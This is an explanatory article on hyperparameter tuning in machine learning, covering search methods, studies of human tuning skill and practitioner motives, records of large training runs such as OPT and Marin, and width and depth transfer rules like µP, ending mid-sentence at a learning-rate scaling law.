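# Hyperparameter tuning as human work in machine learning: what it costs, and whether it limits the automation of AI research

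## What hyperparameters are and how people search for good ones

Hyperparameters are the settings of a machine-learning system that are not learned in training. A neural network, the kind of model behind current language and image systems, consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit its training data. Before training starts, somebody has to choose the hyperparameters, such as the size of the steps, the number of layers in the network and the number of examples used in each step. People find good values mostly by trying some, comparing the results and trying others, which practitioners call tuning. Tuning takes computing time and people's time, and how much of it still needs a person bears on how much AI research AI systems could do by themselves.

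(The name is a slight misnomer. In Bayesian statistics a hyperparameter is a parameter of a prior distribution, which a learning rate is not. Google's *FAQ* on tuning neural networks recommends "metaparameter" for research papers but keeps the usual word, because the field has long since settled on it.)

### One optimisation inside another

Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, write the task as one minimisation nested in another. In slightly simpler symbols than theirs:

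$$\min_{h \in H} \; L_{\text{val}}\big(w(h)\big) \qquad \text{where} \quad w(h) = \text{Train}(D, h)$$

Here $h$ is one complete choice of hyperparameters, and $H$ is the search space, which lists the hyperparameters to tune and the range allowed for each. $\text{Train}(D, h)$ trains a model on the data $D$ with those settings and returns the weights $w(h)$. $L_{\text{val}}$ is the validation loss, the model's error on data held back from training. Computing the validation loss for one $h$ requires first training a model with it, which may take minutes or days. One such run is a trial. The tuning budget is the number of trials somebody can pay for, or their total computing time.

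$h$ has to be chosen using held-back validation data, because minimising training loss over $h$ and $w$ together would choose some settings badly. Weight decay, for example, pulls every weight a little towards zero. This keeps the model from fitting accidents of its training data but usually raises the training loss, so joint minimisation would turn the weight decay down as far as it could. Franceschi and colleagues work through a similar penalty in a text classifier, with a strength anywhere between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{5}$, and joint minimisation picks $10^{-5}$ whatever the data look like. The winner of many trials may also owe part of its score to luck on the particular validation examples, so a fair estimate of its quality needs a separate test set that played no part in the choice.

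The same outer search applies to choices that involve no training. People who evaluate a finished language model insert each question into a prompt template, a fixed wording and layout, and the score can depend on the template. Each trial runs the model on a set of questions with one template, which takes little compute.

### The main settings and what they do

The learning rate is usually the first hyperparameter people tune. Each training step computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves each weight downhill by its gradient times the learning rate. *Linear regression*, a lesson in Google's machine-learning course, gives an example in which the gradient is 2.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, so the weight moves by 0.025.

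A toy example shows how much the learning rate matters. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and the loss is $w^2/2$, so the best weight is 0 and the gradient is $w$. Each update multiplies the weight by one minus the learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, the weight is still 82% of its starting value after twenty updates, and the loss falls so slowly that its curve looks almost flat. At 0.5, the weight halves with every update and is practically 0 after twenty. At 1.9, the weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other and closes in slowly. At 2.1, every jump lands further out than the last, and after twenty updates the loss is 45 times its starting value.

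In real networks, the loss is steep in some directions and shallow in others, and a learning rate high enough to make progress in the shallow directions may overshoot in the steep ones. This makes their loss curves messier. In Google's example of a run with too high a rate, the loss falls quickly, shoots up at around step 10,000 and then slowly comes down again. Other runs diverge and end in NaN ("not a number") values. This complicates tuning because the best rate is often just below the point where the instability starts.

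Most training runs therefore vary the rate over time. During warmup it climbs from near zero to a peak, and during decay it sinks again. Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026), in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, split such a schedule into a base learning rate, which sets the height of the peak, and a shape, and searched for the best shapes by brute force. They ran more than ten million short trainings of a small image classifier and more than a million of a small language model. The best schedules spent 10 to 30% of training on warmup and the rest on decay, even when the search was free to do neither. Once a schedule had both, the base rate mattered far more than the exact shape. Shape was still worth something: the best flexible schedules brought the image classifier's training error to about 6.3%, against 9.2% for the popular cosine-shaped decay. (The runs were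 short on purpose, because with enough steps most reasonable schedules end up in much the same place. The gap would probably shrink in longer training.)

The settings also interact, which is much of why tuning is laborious. When Naganuma and colleagues trained an image classifier with a weight decay of 0.01, the schedule that had worked best without weight decay gave a training error of 53%, while a schedule chosen for that weight decay gave 41%. Changing only the batch size, the number of examples that go into each update, often changes the validation score, but according to Google the difference typically disappears once someone retunes the learning rate and other settings for the new batch size. So a drop in the score after changing one setting doesn't show that the new value is worse, since the other settings may need retuning.

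Depth (the number of layers) and width (the size of each layer) are hyperparameters too, and they also determine what a model costs to run. For a sense of how many settings a small project has, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tuned a language model of about 50 million weights whose training script exposed 14 of them. Half of the list:

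| Setting | What it controls | Range searched | Starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | number of layers | 4 to 24 | 8 |
| Aspect ratio | width relative to depth | 32 to 128 | 64 |
| Total batch size | amount of data per update | 65,536 to 2,097,152 | 524,288 |
| Matrix learning rate | step size for the weight matrices | 0.005 to 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Weight decay | pull of the weights towards zero | 0 to 0.5 | 0.2 |
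| Warmup ratio | share of training spent raising the rate | 0 to 0.3 | 0 |
| Warmdown ratio | share of training spent lowering it | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.5 |

The other seven include three more learning rates for different parts of the network. The starting configuration has no warmup, although every good schedule that Naganuma and colleagues found for their two networks included it, so good values do not necessarily carry over from one setup to another.

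### Hand tuning, grids and random draws

Hyperparameter tuning began as manual work, in which a person runs a trial, looks at the loss curve, changes a setting and runs another trial. According to *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, an early paper on automating tuning, people kept doing it by hand for so long because they can be very efficient when only a few trials are possible. Someone who tunes by hand also learns how the model behaves. But Franceschi and colleagues point out that the steps are hard for others to retrace, and that a person who repeatedly adjusts settings in response to validation results may overfit the validation data.

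Grid search is a systematic alternative that tries every combination of a few chosen values for each setting. Each added setting multiplies the number of combinations, so five values for each of 14 settings make $5^{14}$, or about 6.1 billion. Ferreira and colleagues' trials took five minutes each on one graphics processor, so the full grid would need about 509 million GPU-hours (hours of running one graphics processor), or 58,000 years on a single processor. Even two values per setting would take 57 days on one processor.

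Random search draws each trial independently from the allowed ranges. Each trial has a 95% chance of missing the best 5% of the search space, so the chance that 60 trials all miss it is $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%. Sixty trials therefore have a slightly better than 95% chance of landing there at least once, regardless of how many hyperparameters are being tuned.

A point in the best 5% of the search space may still be poor if only a tiny fraction of the space is any good. Reaching the best 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 random trials. Franceschi and colleagues give an example in which a trial succeeds only if every setting that matters falls in the right half of its range. With three such settings, 23 trials are enough for 95% confidence of at least one success. With 14 settings, the same formula gives about 49,000 trials.

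Random search thus depends on few settings mattering. Bergstra and Bengio argued that this is the normal case in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2012), the paper that made random search a standard method. Their example has nine trials and two settings, one important and one nearly irrelevant. A three-by-three grid tries only three values of the important setting, each three times, while nine random draws try nine. A grid could put all its trials on the important setting if one knew beforehand which it was, but usually one does not. When Bergstra and Bengio tuned small networks with seven settings on eight image-classification datasets, between one and four settings accounted for most of the variation. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important settings differed between datasets.

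On those datasets, 8 random trials matched or beat grid searches that averaged 100 trials. After Bergstra and Bengio widened the search space to include several ways of preprocessing the images, random search needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently, but with 64 it found better models than those found in the narrower space. Random search did less well against an earlier team's careful mix of hand tuning and grid search for deep belief networks, an older and more complicated type of model with 32 settings. It tied on four of seven datasets, won on one and lost on two.

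### Searches that use earlier results

Neither a grid nor random search makes any use of what earlier trials have shown. Bayesian optimisation does, in a loop:

1. Run a few trials at random.
2. Fit a cheap statistical model, the surrogate, that predicts the validation loss for any settings and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.
3. Pick the settings that look most worth trying, by a formula that weighs a low predicted loss against high uncertainty.
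4. Run that trial, add its result to the data and return to step 2.

One common formula for step 3 subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the predicted loss and picks the settings with the lowest result. Suppose the surrogate predicts a loss of 3.00 for settings A, give or take 0.02, and 3.05 for settings B, give or take 0.10. With a multiple of 1, A scores 2.98 and B scores 2.95, so the next trial tests B, which has a worse predicted loss but more uncertainty. With a multiple of 0.5, A scores 2.99 and B scores 3.00, so the next trial tests A. The multiple is another setting that somebody has to choose. In its basic form, the method proposes one trial at a time, which wastes a cluster of machines that could run many at once, and the most common type of surrogate becomes slow after a few thousand trials.

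Ferreira and colleagues compared search methods by running each one three times, for 24 hours on one processor, starting from a validation loss of about 0.991 (in bits per byte of text). Random search lowered the loss to 0.9873 on average. TPE, a Bayesian method that models where good and bad settings lie, lowered it to 0.9768, nearly four times the improvement. Much of the difference came from avoiding failures, since 56% of the random trials ran out of memory, against 11% for TPE. The experiment also included AI agents, which are language models that edit the training code, run it and read the results.

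Another way to save compute is to stop bad trials early. Successive halving starts many trials with a little training each, ranks them, keeps the best fraction, trains those for longer and repeats. With 27 candidates and a rule that keeps a third each time, all 27 train for one pass over the data, the best 9 continue to three passes, the best 3 to nine, and one goes on to 27. That adds up to 81 passes, whereas training every candidate to the end would have taken 729. The method works well only if early rankings predict final ones. A low learning rate or a long warmup can look bad after one pass but good after 27, and successive halving will have dropped it by then. Hyperband, a later variant, reduces this risk by running successive halving several times with different minimum amounts of training per trial, which takes some extra compute.

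### Which settings to tune in a comparison

Researchers more often want to know whether a change helps than to produce one good model, and then they have to decide what to tune on each side of the comparison. *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, part of Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023), sorts hyperparameters by their role in the experiment. Scientific hyperparameters are those whose effect the researcher wants to measure. Nuisance hyperparameters need separate tuning for each value of the scientific ones to make the comparison fair. Fixed hyperparameters stay constant, so the conclusion holds only for those values.

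In an experiment testing whether more layers lower the validation error, depth is the scientific hyperparameter. The learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter, because the best rate generally changes with depth, and a deep network may do worse only because it was trained at a shallow network's learning rate. The activation function (the simple non-linear formula applied inside each layer) can stay fixed if earlier experiments suggest that the best choice does not depend on depth. In a different experiment, the activation function might be the scientific hyperparameter.

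The same logic applies to comparing a new method with its baseline, the existing method it is meant to improve on, and to an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed. Ideally, researchers would treat every hyperparameter except the scientific ones as a nuisance and tune them all. No budget allows this, and spreading a small budget over many hyperparameters means tuning each of them badly. For Adam, the usual algorithm for updating weights, the rule of thumb on Google's *learning rate* page is to tune only the learning rate with fewer than 10 trials, add a second Adam setting with 10 to 25, and add a third with more than 25.

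### What the user still has to choose

All of these methods search within a space that someone has defined. Ferreira and colleagues used a program to select their 14 settings from the training script, but they set the ranges by hand. Google holds that no algorithm can efficiently search the full space of possible configurations without human guidance, though it made that judgement before AI agents took up this work. It advises checking where the best trial landed, because a range was probably too narrow if the best trial lies near its edge. Rules that predict good settings, or carry them over from a small model to a large one (hyperparameter transfer), can narrow the ranges.

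The choice of which hyperparameters to tune can matter more than the search method. Franceschi and colleagues describe a case from sentiment analysis, the task of telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Along with the usual settings, researchers tuned how their program turned text into numbers, a step other teams had left fixed. The tuned program, a plain logistic regression, classified 91.56% of reviews correctly, compared with 91.58% and 92.22% for two neural networks of the kind that performed best at the time.

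Someone also has to choose the metric. Validation loss is the default, but a company may care as much about speed or memory. DeepMind's researchers tuned AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, by its win rate against a fixed version of itself, which Bayesian optimisation raised from 50% to 66.5%. Changing the metric can change which settings come out best, even with the same trials. Naganuma and colleagues found that the best learning rates for their image classifier were lower when they judged schedules by test error instead of training error.

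Random search has no natural end point, so in practice people mostly stop when the budget runs out; Google advises "sampling what you can afford". More trials find better settings, but they also increase the chance that the best result is partly luck. Runs that differ only in their random starting point and data order end with different losses, a variation known as seed noise, and picking the best of many results favours runs that this noise happened to help. Naganuma and colleagues measured this effect on a linear-regression problem simple enough for them to calculate the best possible schedule. After a search over 3,600 shapes per family, with 100 runs for each shape, most of the winners appeared to beat the theoretical optimum, which no schedule can do on average. With 1,000 runs each, they all came out slightly worse than the optimum. Because of seed noise, Google's guide suggests rerunning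 the best trial several times before adopting its settings, if the budget allows.

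## The view that tuning is skilled human work that published results leave out

Some people think that finding good settings is a skill learned by training many models, and that papers leave most of this work out. Machine-learning papers usually report the settings the researchers ended up with, but much less about how they found them. Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, complained in a blog post that the standard practice is to "publish a few good settings, and none of the settings that failed". Irpan compares tuning to playing a slot machine, but thinks people get better at it as they train more models, because they develop a feel for which settings matter and learn to recognise the common ways training goes wrong. They pass this knowledge on informally, as tips.

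Researchers jokingly call this work "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its error. Wiktionary's *graduate student descent* attributes the name to the machine-learning theorist David McAllester. It cites slides from December 2011 that quote him and a tweet by someone who heard a version of the joke from him that year. In a 2021 podcast interview, Software Engineering Daily's *SED1272 Mark Saroufim*, Saroufim claimed to have coined the term, but the earliest recorded uses are ten years older. The joke is still current. In *Hyperband*, a set of slides for a 2026 conference, Jamieson puts the label "Grad Student Descent" on a picture of someone who has tried five configurations and wonders where to go next.

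Critics use the name for a way of doing research, which *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) describes as a loop. A student starts from an existing model, changes something without a firm hypothesis, keeps going in whatever direction brings small gains, and stops at a result good enough to publish. The student thinks of an explanation only after that, and presents it in the paper as if it had come first. On this account, papers leave out the failed trials and the fact that the reasoning came after the result.

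The joke about "graduate student descent" doesn't quite fit the claim that tuning takes skill. In an essay excerpted in Changelog's *Machine Learning*, Saroufim calls it one of the most reliable routes to a top score and notes that a lab can spread it over as many students as it has. Work that divides so easily among interchangeable people seems to require more patience than expertise, and a program could presumably do it. Irpan's feel for the settings would be harder to automate, and an experiment can test whether it exists.

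### An experiment with 31 people

In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave 31 people up to two hours to tune the same network on the same images and reach the highest accuracy they could. The network was SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, which trained on 13,000 photographs to sort images into ten classes. Participants controlled 15 settings through a web page. They had to choose four themselves: the number of passes over the data, the batch size, the loss function and the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights). The other 11, including the learning rate and the weight decay, had common default values that participants could change. Participants could watch the loss during a trial, stop the trial early if it looked bad, and see the validation accuracy of each finished trial.

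At the end, Anand and colleagues trained the network ten times with each person's chosen settings, using a different random seed each time, and measured its accuracy on separate test images. It is therefore unlikely that anyone did well just because of a lucky seed.

People with more experience of deep learning got better results. The rank correlation between months of experience and final accuracy was 0.60, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Experienced participants also needed fewer trials to reach an accuracy of 25% or 50%. The 31 participants tried 463 combinations of settings, about 15 each. Their final accuracies averaged 55.9%, with a standard deviation of 26 points. Even among the most experienced, the choice of settings could make a difference of 5%.

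Some of this advantage came from leaving the 11 optional settings at their defaults in the first trial and building on that, as most of the experienced participants did. Novices tended to start changing them right away. Everyone who started from the defaults ended above 50%. Knowing to leave these settings alone at first is useful, but it can be taught in one sentence.

The sample was also small. Anand and colleagues compared 8 novices with no experience, 12 people with less than nine months and 11 with more than nine months, so someone with only a year of practice counted as an expert. They recruited the novices through posters and email groups and the others through a university course on deep learning, so the groups probably differed in other ways, such as programming experience, which may explain part of the result. They compared the groups with Levene's test, which checks whether groups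 differ in spread and gives little evidence about whether one is better on average, so the correlation is the stronger evidence.

The experiment covered one task and one network, and participants didn't know the dataset's name or the network's design. This kept the contest fair, but it also took away knowledge that specialists would normally use, so the results may understate what they can do.

Anand and colleagues did not compare their participants with a search program. They trained the network with 320 random combinations, which reached 41.8% on average, but a random search keeps its best result, and the best of 15 would usually score well above that average. The experiment therefore gives decent evidence that experienced people tune better than beginners, but no evidence that they tune better than software given the same two hours.

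### Why people still tune by hand

Hand tuning was common when Anand and colleagues ran their experiment. Xavier Bouthillier and Gaël Varoquaux asked authors at two leading conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020, how they had run their experiments, and 35.6% and 48.6% replied, respectively. Varoquaux reports in *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* that the vast majority of papers with experiments involved some tuning. Almost half of the authors who tuned did so by hand, and most of the others used grid search. They typically tuned three to five hyperparameters with fewer than 50 trials, which is a small number, since a grid with three values for each of four hyperparameters needs 81.

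The figures are old, but researchers still tune by hand. For *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a paper on how language models recover from corrupted input, the researchers tried three learning rates and three batch sizes by hand and chose among them based on validation loss and training stability.

In *Practitioner Motives to Use Different Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, Kannengießer, Hasebrook and colleagues (2025) studied why people tune by hand when better search methods are freely available. They interviewed 20 practitioners, 14 of them in universities, and then surveyed 49 others online about the reasons the interviewees gave. Hand tuning was the most common method in the survey, ahead of grid search and Bayesian optimisation.

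Many people tune by hand because they want to understand the model. Interviewees described guessing what a setting does, changing it and seeing at once whether they were right. One had altered a standard architecture, did not know what problems to expect, and wanted to see them as they came up. Another needed the model's output to be smooth, which is easy to recognise on a plot but hard to define as a metric for a search program. In the survey, 67% of respondents had tuned partly to understand their models better, and this was the only goal they linked much more strongly with hand tuning than with any program.

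Limited computing was another reason for tuning by hand. When each trial takes a lot of computing, people who think they know the model well expect to need fewer trials than a program would. But Kannengießer and colleagues know of no good evidence that hand tuning beats the more advanced methods, and they cite several studies in which it did worse. Their survey participants also reported less success in saving computation by hand than with Bayesian optimisation.

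Trust also mattered to the interviewees. Two had ruled out Bayesian optimisation because they did not understand how it worked, and another disliked random search because it felt uncontrolled. The Mila institute in Montreal found similar reasons in an in-house survey. Its paper *Improved Deep Learning Workflows Through Hyperparameter Optimization with Oríon* reports that researchers found the tools too complicated, lacked the computing power, and believed they could do better by hand.

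Some reasons for choosing a tuning method are unrelated to how well it works. One academic tuned by hand to avoid arguing with colleagues over a shared cluster. Two others used grid search because their readers would have expected an explanation of anything more sophisticated. One interviewee would probably use random search if they only wanted to find the best model, they had little time and nobody asked how they had found it.

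All of this evidence is self-reported and comes from a small group. Of the 166 people who began the survey, 49 finished it, and most of the interviewees were doctoral students. The interviews explain well why people still tune by hand, but people may keep doing so without being especially good at it.

### Records of large training runs

Nobody can run dozens of full-length trials of the largest models, because one run takes weeks or months on hundreds of processors. Instead, people tune small models first, then watch the large run and change its settings when something goes wrong. A few teams have published records of this work.

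The best-known early record is the logbook that Meta's researchers released in 2022 with OPT-175B, their language model with 175 billion weights. A forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, describes the logbook as 114 pages covering months of round-the-clock work by nine people. Much of that work was maintenance. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team manually restarted training at least 35 times in two months after hardware failures and replaced more than 100 machines.

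They also faced divergences, where the loss suddenly rose and did not come back down. Each time, they went back to an earlier saved copy of the model, lowered the learning rate and continued from there. Choosing the copy took some judgement. They looked for a point where the loss scaler, a multiplier that stops tiny gradients from being rounded to zero, was still at 1 or above, and where the activations in the last layer would then shrink instead of growing without limit. Early in the run they also lowered the threshold for gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried a simpler optimiser too, but progress stalled and they switched back.

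The table of models in Zhang and colleagues' paper gives a single peak learning rate for OPT-175B, $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$. They planned to raise the learning rate over 2,000 warmup steps and then lower it linearly. They also plot the schedule they actually used, including the repairs they made during training, which someone who copied only the table would miss.

The team that trained *BloombergGPT* (2023), a language model for finance, made similar changes late in a 53-day run. When the validation loss stopped improving, they cut the learning rate by a third at step 115,500, then halved it at step 129,900 and again at step 137,100. The loss still did not improve, so they stopped 2,100 steps later, with a fifth of the data unused.

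A more recent record shows the reasoning in more detail. Marin is an open project, with roots at Stanford, that publishes its experiments as it runs them. In 2025 its team was training a model with 32 billion weights when the training loss began to jump suddenly, though it usually recovered after a few steps. After the team posted the curve online, some people said the run was doomed, while others whom the team trusted said privately that it was probably fine. According to Marin's report on the spikes, the team carried on because the loss kept recovering and the model was doing much better than their earlier ones had with the same amount of computing.

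They still tried to get rid of the spikes by tightening the gradient clipping, skipping steps with unusual losses or gradients, and limiting the size of the updates. None of this helped much, although they noticed that an unusually large update came before every spike. Then, after a spike that looked small on the plot, the loss settled at a higher level than before. They tried skipping the step that had caused the spike, and they tried another optimiser, Muon, which looked good until its loss shifted upwards too. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) adds that they rebuilt the optimiser's internal state, a procedure they called "necromancy", and that it didn't work either.

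The team concluded that the architecture was causing the problem. In a language model, comparisons between vectors called queries and keys determine which earlier words matter for the current one. If these vectors grow too large during training, the comparisons become extreme, and a small update can change the output a lot. A known remedy, QK-Norm, rescales queries and keys to a standard size before each comparison. The team added it in the middle of the run, kept the weights and the optimiser's state, and repeated the learning-rate warmup. The model caught up with its old loss after about 6.5 billion tokens (word fragments), or roughly 200 updates in a run of 192,000, and the spikes stopped.

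By their own account, the team had known that the fix, QK-Norm, was a good idea but had been "too proud, too foolish to try" it. Their trial runs with 22 and 70 billion weights had gone smoothly without it, so they thought they didn't need it. They lacked the judgement to see that this particular run did, and the experienced people they consulted disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

Marin's retrospective gives the number of tokens for each phase of the run, but even in this open project, the headline running total excludes the short diagnostic runs that the team later threw away. The page does describe those runs, which is more than most papers do.

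A first diagnosis can mislead, as it did with an earlier Marin model of 8 billion weights. The team suspected that they had not lowered the learning rate far enough at the end of training, so in Marin's *898 Tootsie Soft-Raccoon* they lowered it from $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$ to a tenth of that. The loss fell for most of the way and then began to rise. They guessed that the rate should not go below some floor, and in Marin's *916 Tootsie Hypnotic Spoonbill* they stopped at about $3 \times 10^{-5}$. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* records that they later found a different cause. The model's raw output scores were exploding, and a small penalty on large scores, known as z-loss, could keep them in check. Somebody who saw only the second run's settings might have concluded that learning rates in general should not go below that floor.

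### Ordinary engineering or tacit skill

One could object that tuning is ordinary engineering. Chemists do not report how often they repaired a pump, and a reader who wants to rebuild a model needs its final settings, not the history of how they were found. Tuning may also take less work as training recipes mature. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes three language models, the largest of which has 400 billion weights and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. All three finished training without a loss spike.

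The objection is right about much of the labour. Readers can learn about language models without knowing about OPT's 35 hardware restarts, and the final settings are usually enough to train the same model again. But someone with different data or a larger network will have to search again, and would save time by knowing what failed. Final settings are also not enough to judge a comparison between two methods, because a difference in tuning effort can be mistaken for a difference in quality. A run without spikes may still have needed many small trials beforehand.

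Reporting a hyperparameter search can take little space. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* lists the values tried and the reasons for the choice in a few sentences. Other papers could do the same and add the number of trials and the fixes that failed, while leaving out routine maintenance.

A task can take months and need little skill, so how long tuning takes doesn't show whether it is skilled work. *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the interview study, lists tacit knowledge among the reasons why nobody can replicate hand tuning. Tacit knowledge is what people can use but cannot fully put into words. Neither long hours nor a good result after many trials is evidence of it.

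Extending the experiment by Anand and colleagues would give better evidence. Experts, beginners with a good written guide, and a search program would tune the same network with the same number of trials. If the beginners with the guide did as well as the experts, the experts' knowledge would be real but easy to write down. If the program needed ten times as many trials to match the experts, their skill would save that much computing. There would be good reason to think the experts know something the guide doesn't contain only if they stayed ahead of the guided beginners. The sticky-note advice about defaults suggests a guide would close at least part of the gap.

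The judgements in the training logs would need a different test. One could show people a loss curve up to a spike, ask them whether the loss will return to its old level, and compare their answers with those of a simple rule. Parts of this judgement are already explicit. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, defines a spike as beginning when the loss rises more than 5 units above its recent median, where a unit is the typical recent deviation from that median. The spike ends once the loss has stayed within 2 units of the median for three steps. A program can apply this rule without experience. But the recent median moves with the loss. If the loss settled at a higher level, as it did after the spike that forced Marin's team to change their architecture, the median would eventually catch up and the spike would count as over.

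## The view that theory and good defaults can make tuning unnecessary

If good settings followed from theory, nobody would need a feel for them. Some researchers think this is within reach, at least for training large language models, where a bad learning rate is expensive and nobody can afford many trials. Microsoft's *µTransfer* announces the best-known method of this kind, which carries settings from a small model to a large one, and says it can speed up research "by greatly reducing the need to guess which training hyperparameters to use". Other groups have fitted formulas for the best learning rate to thousands of training runs, or built optimisers that set their own step size.

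### Why wide networks need smaller steps

The best learning rate for a narrow network is usually wrong for a wide one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained simple image classifiers with layer widths ranging from 256 to 8,192 units. The best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over that range, and the rate that was best for the narrowest network worked very badly for the widest.

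The reason is that random numbers mostly cancel when one adds them up, while coordinated ones do not. Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies the $n$ outputs of the layer below by $n$ weights and adds up the products, where $n$ is the width. With Adam as the optimiser, the argument runs as follows:

1. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative products largely cancel. Their sum is about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as a single product. Starting weights of size $1/\sqrt{n}$ (a variance of $1/n$) therefore keep the sum at an ordinary size at any width.
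2. Updates are not random. Training changes each weight in a direction that depends on the input it multiplies, so the effects of the $n$ changes tend to add up instead of cancelling. Together they can be about $n$ times as large as one.
3. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, however large or small the gradient is. One update can therefore change the unit's output by about $n$ times the learning rate.
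4. To keep that change the same in a wider network, the learning rate has to fall in proportion to $1/n$.

Suppose somebody tunes a network of width 256 and finds that a hidden-layer learning rate of 0.01 works best. With inputs of size 1, an update can change a unit's output by up to 256 × 0.01 = 2.56. At width 4,096, the same rate would allow a change of up to 40.96. Dividing the rate by 16, to 0.000625, brings the maximum change back to 2.56.

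Lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth for the whole network would leave a language model's word embeddings hardly learning. The first layer turns each word into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and an update at a given learning rate changes these numbers by the same amount at any width. Using one learning rate for a whole standard network is therefore a compromise, and Yang and colleagues found that very wide networks did worse than they should have even at their best single rate.

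They therefore gave each type of layer its own rule. The full set of rules is the maximal update parametrisation, or µP, so named because every layer changes as much as it can without its outputs growing with the width:

| Weights | Starting variance | Learning rate with Adam | Rate at width 256 | Rate at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | same at every width | same at every width | 0.01 | 0.01 |
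| Hidden | proportional to $1/n$ | proportional to $1/n$ | 0.01 | 0.000625 |
| Output | proportional to $1/n^2$ | proportional to $1/n$ | 0.01 | 0.000625 |

The hidden layers start as they would in a standard network, but the output weights start at size $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. During training the hidden units align with the output weights, so the products in the last layer add up too. With weights of size $1/\sqrt{n}$, their sum would grow like $\sqrt{n}$. For the same reason, µP divides the dot product of a query and a key by their dimension $d$ instead of the standard $\sqrt{d}$.

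### Testing transfer

To use µP, researchers set up a small and a large model by these rules, tune the small one and copy its settings to the large one. Yang and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, which was large at the time. They made a small version with about 40 million weights by reducing the width from 4,096 to 256. They then ran a random search on the small model and trained the large one with the best settings. The search used 7% as much compute as the large run. The large model did better than the published GPT-3 of the same size and about as well as one twice as large.

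Yang and colleagues report two flaws in this test. The large model kept diverging, so they trained it with 32-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit ones used for the original. They also retrained the original with its old settings as a baseline, but mistakenly gave it a different form of attention. The difference in validation loss, 1.98 against 2.03, is therefore partly due to things other than the settings.

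Their experiment on German-to-English translation is cleaner. For the same compute, they could run 5 trials on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide, and they repeated each search 25 times. The median search was only slightly better with µP, at 35.33 against 35.00 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The gap was larger at the 25th percentile, at 35.27 against 33.62, so the main benefit was fewer bad searches. When they copied settings from the narrow model without µP, training diverged.

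It is somewhat puzzling that this works. The small model must be wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, but if it were wide enough to perform like the large one, there would be no point in training the large one. Yang and colleagues left the explanation open. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou with the first formal proof of transfer across width, which covers only networks without non-linear functions. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out that proving the best rate eventually settles as width grows is not quite enough, because it might settle too slowly for a small model to be useful.

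Developers began using µP without waiting for a proof. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several open language models trained with variants of µP. It also reports that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and that configuration files suggest xAI used µP for Grok-2.

### Transfer to deeper networks

Large models are also deeper than small ones, and µP in its original form covers only width. In a transformer, the standard network for language models, each layer computes a correction and adds it to a running total. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, multiply each correction by a factor that shrinks with the number of layers $L$:

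$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + L^{-\alpha} F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the running total at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes. Earlier theory allowed any $\alpha$ from ½ to 1. In a later paper, Yang and others had argued that ½ was best in practice and that no value would let settings truly transfer across depth. Dey and colleagues found that the best learning rate stayed the same from 2 layers to 128 with $\alpha = 1$, but changed with $\alpha = ½$. They call the version with $\alpha = 1$ CompleteP. At 1.9 billion weights, CompleteP needed 12% less compute than µP to reach the same loss in networks of the best shape, and 34% less in networks of 179 layers.

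By contrast, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2025) found in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* that the learning rate transferred across depth with ½ as well as with 1, and that the largest model did slightly better with ½. They also found that CompleteP's rule for one of Adam's minor settings contained an error and that its published code did not follow the CompleteP paper's recommendation for that setting. Dey and colleagues have since corrected both. It is unclear whether the error explains the disagreement.

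Whether settings transfer across depth was still an open question in 2026. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule that scales the learning rate in proportion to depth to the power of −3/2, so a network four times as deep gets an eighth of the rate. The paper reports that the rule held across several kinds of network when depth was counted in a way that suited each. But *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes the literature as divided on the question.

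### Formulas fitted to many runs

One can also skip the theory and measure. In *Predictable Scale* (2025), Li, Zheng and colleagues trained 3,700 language models, which took nearly a million GPU-hours. For each of several model sizes and amounts of data, they tried a grid of learning rates and batch sizes and noted which pair gave the lowest loss. Then they took logarithms and fitted straight lines through the winners. The result, which they call the Step Law, is

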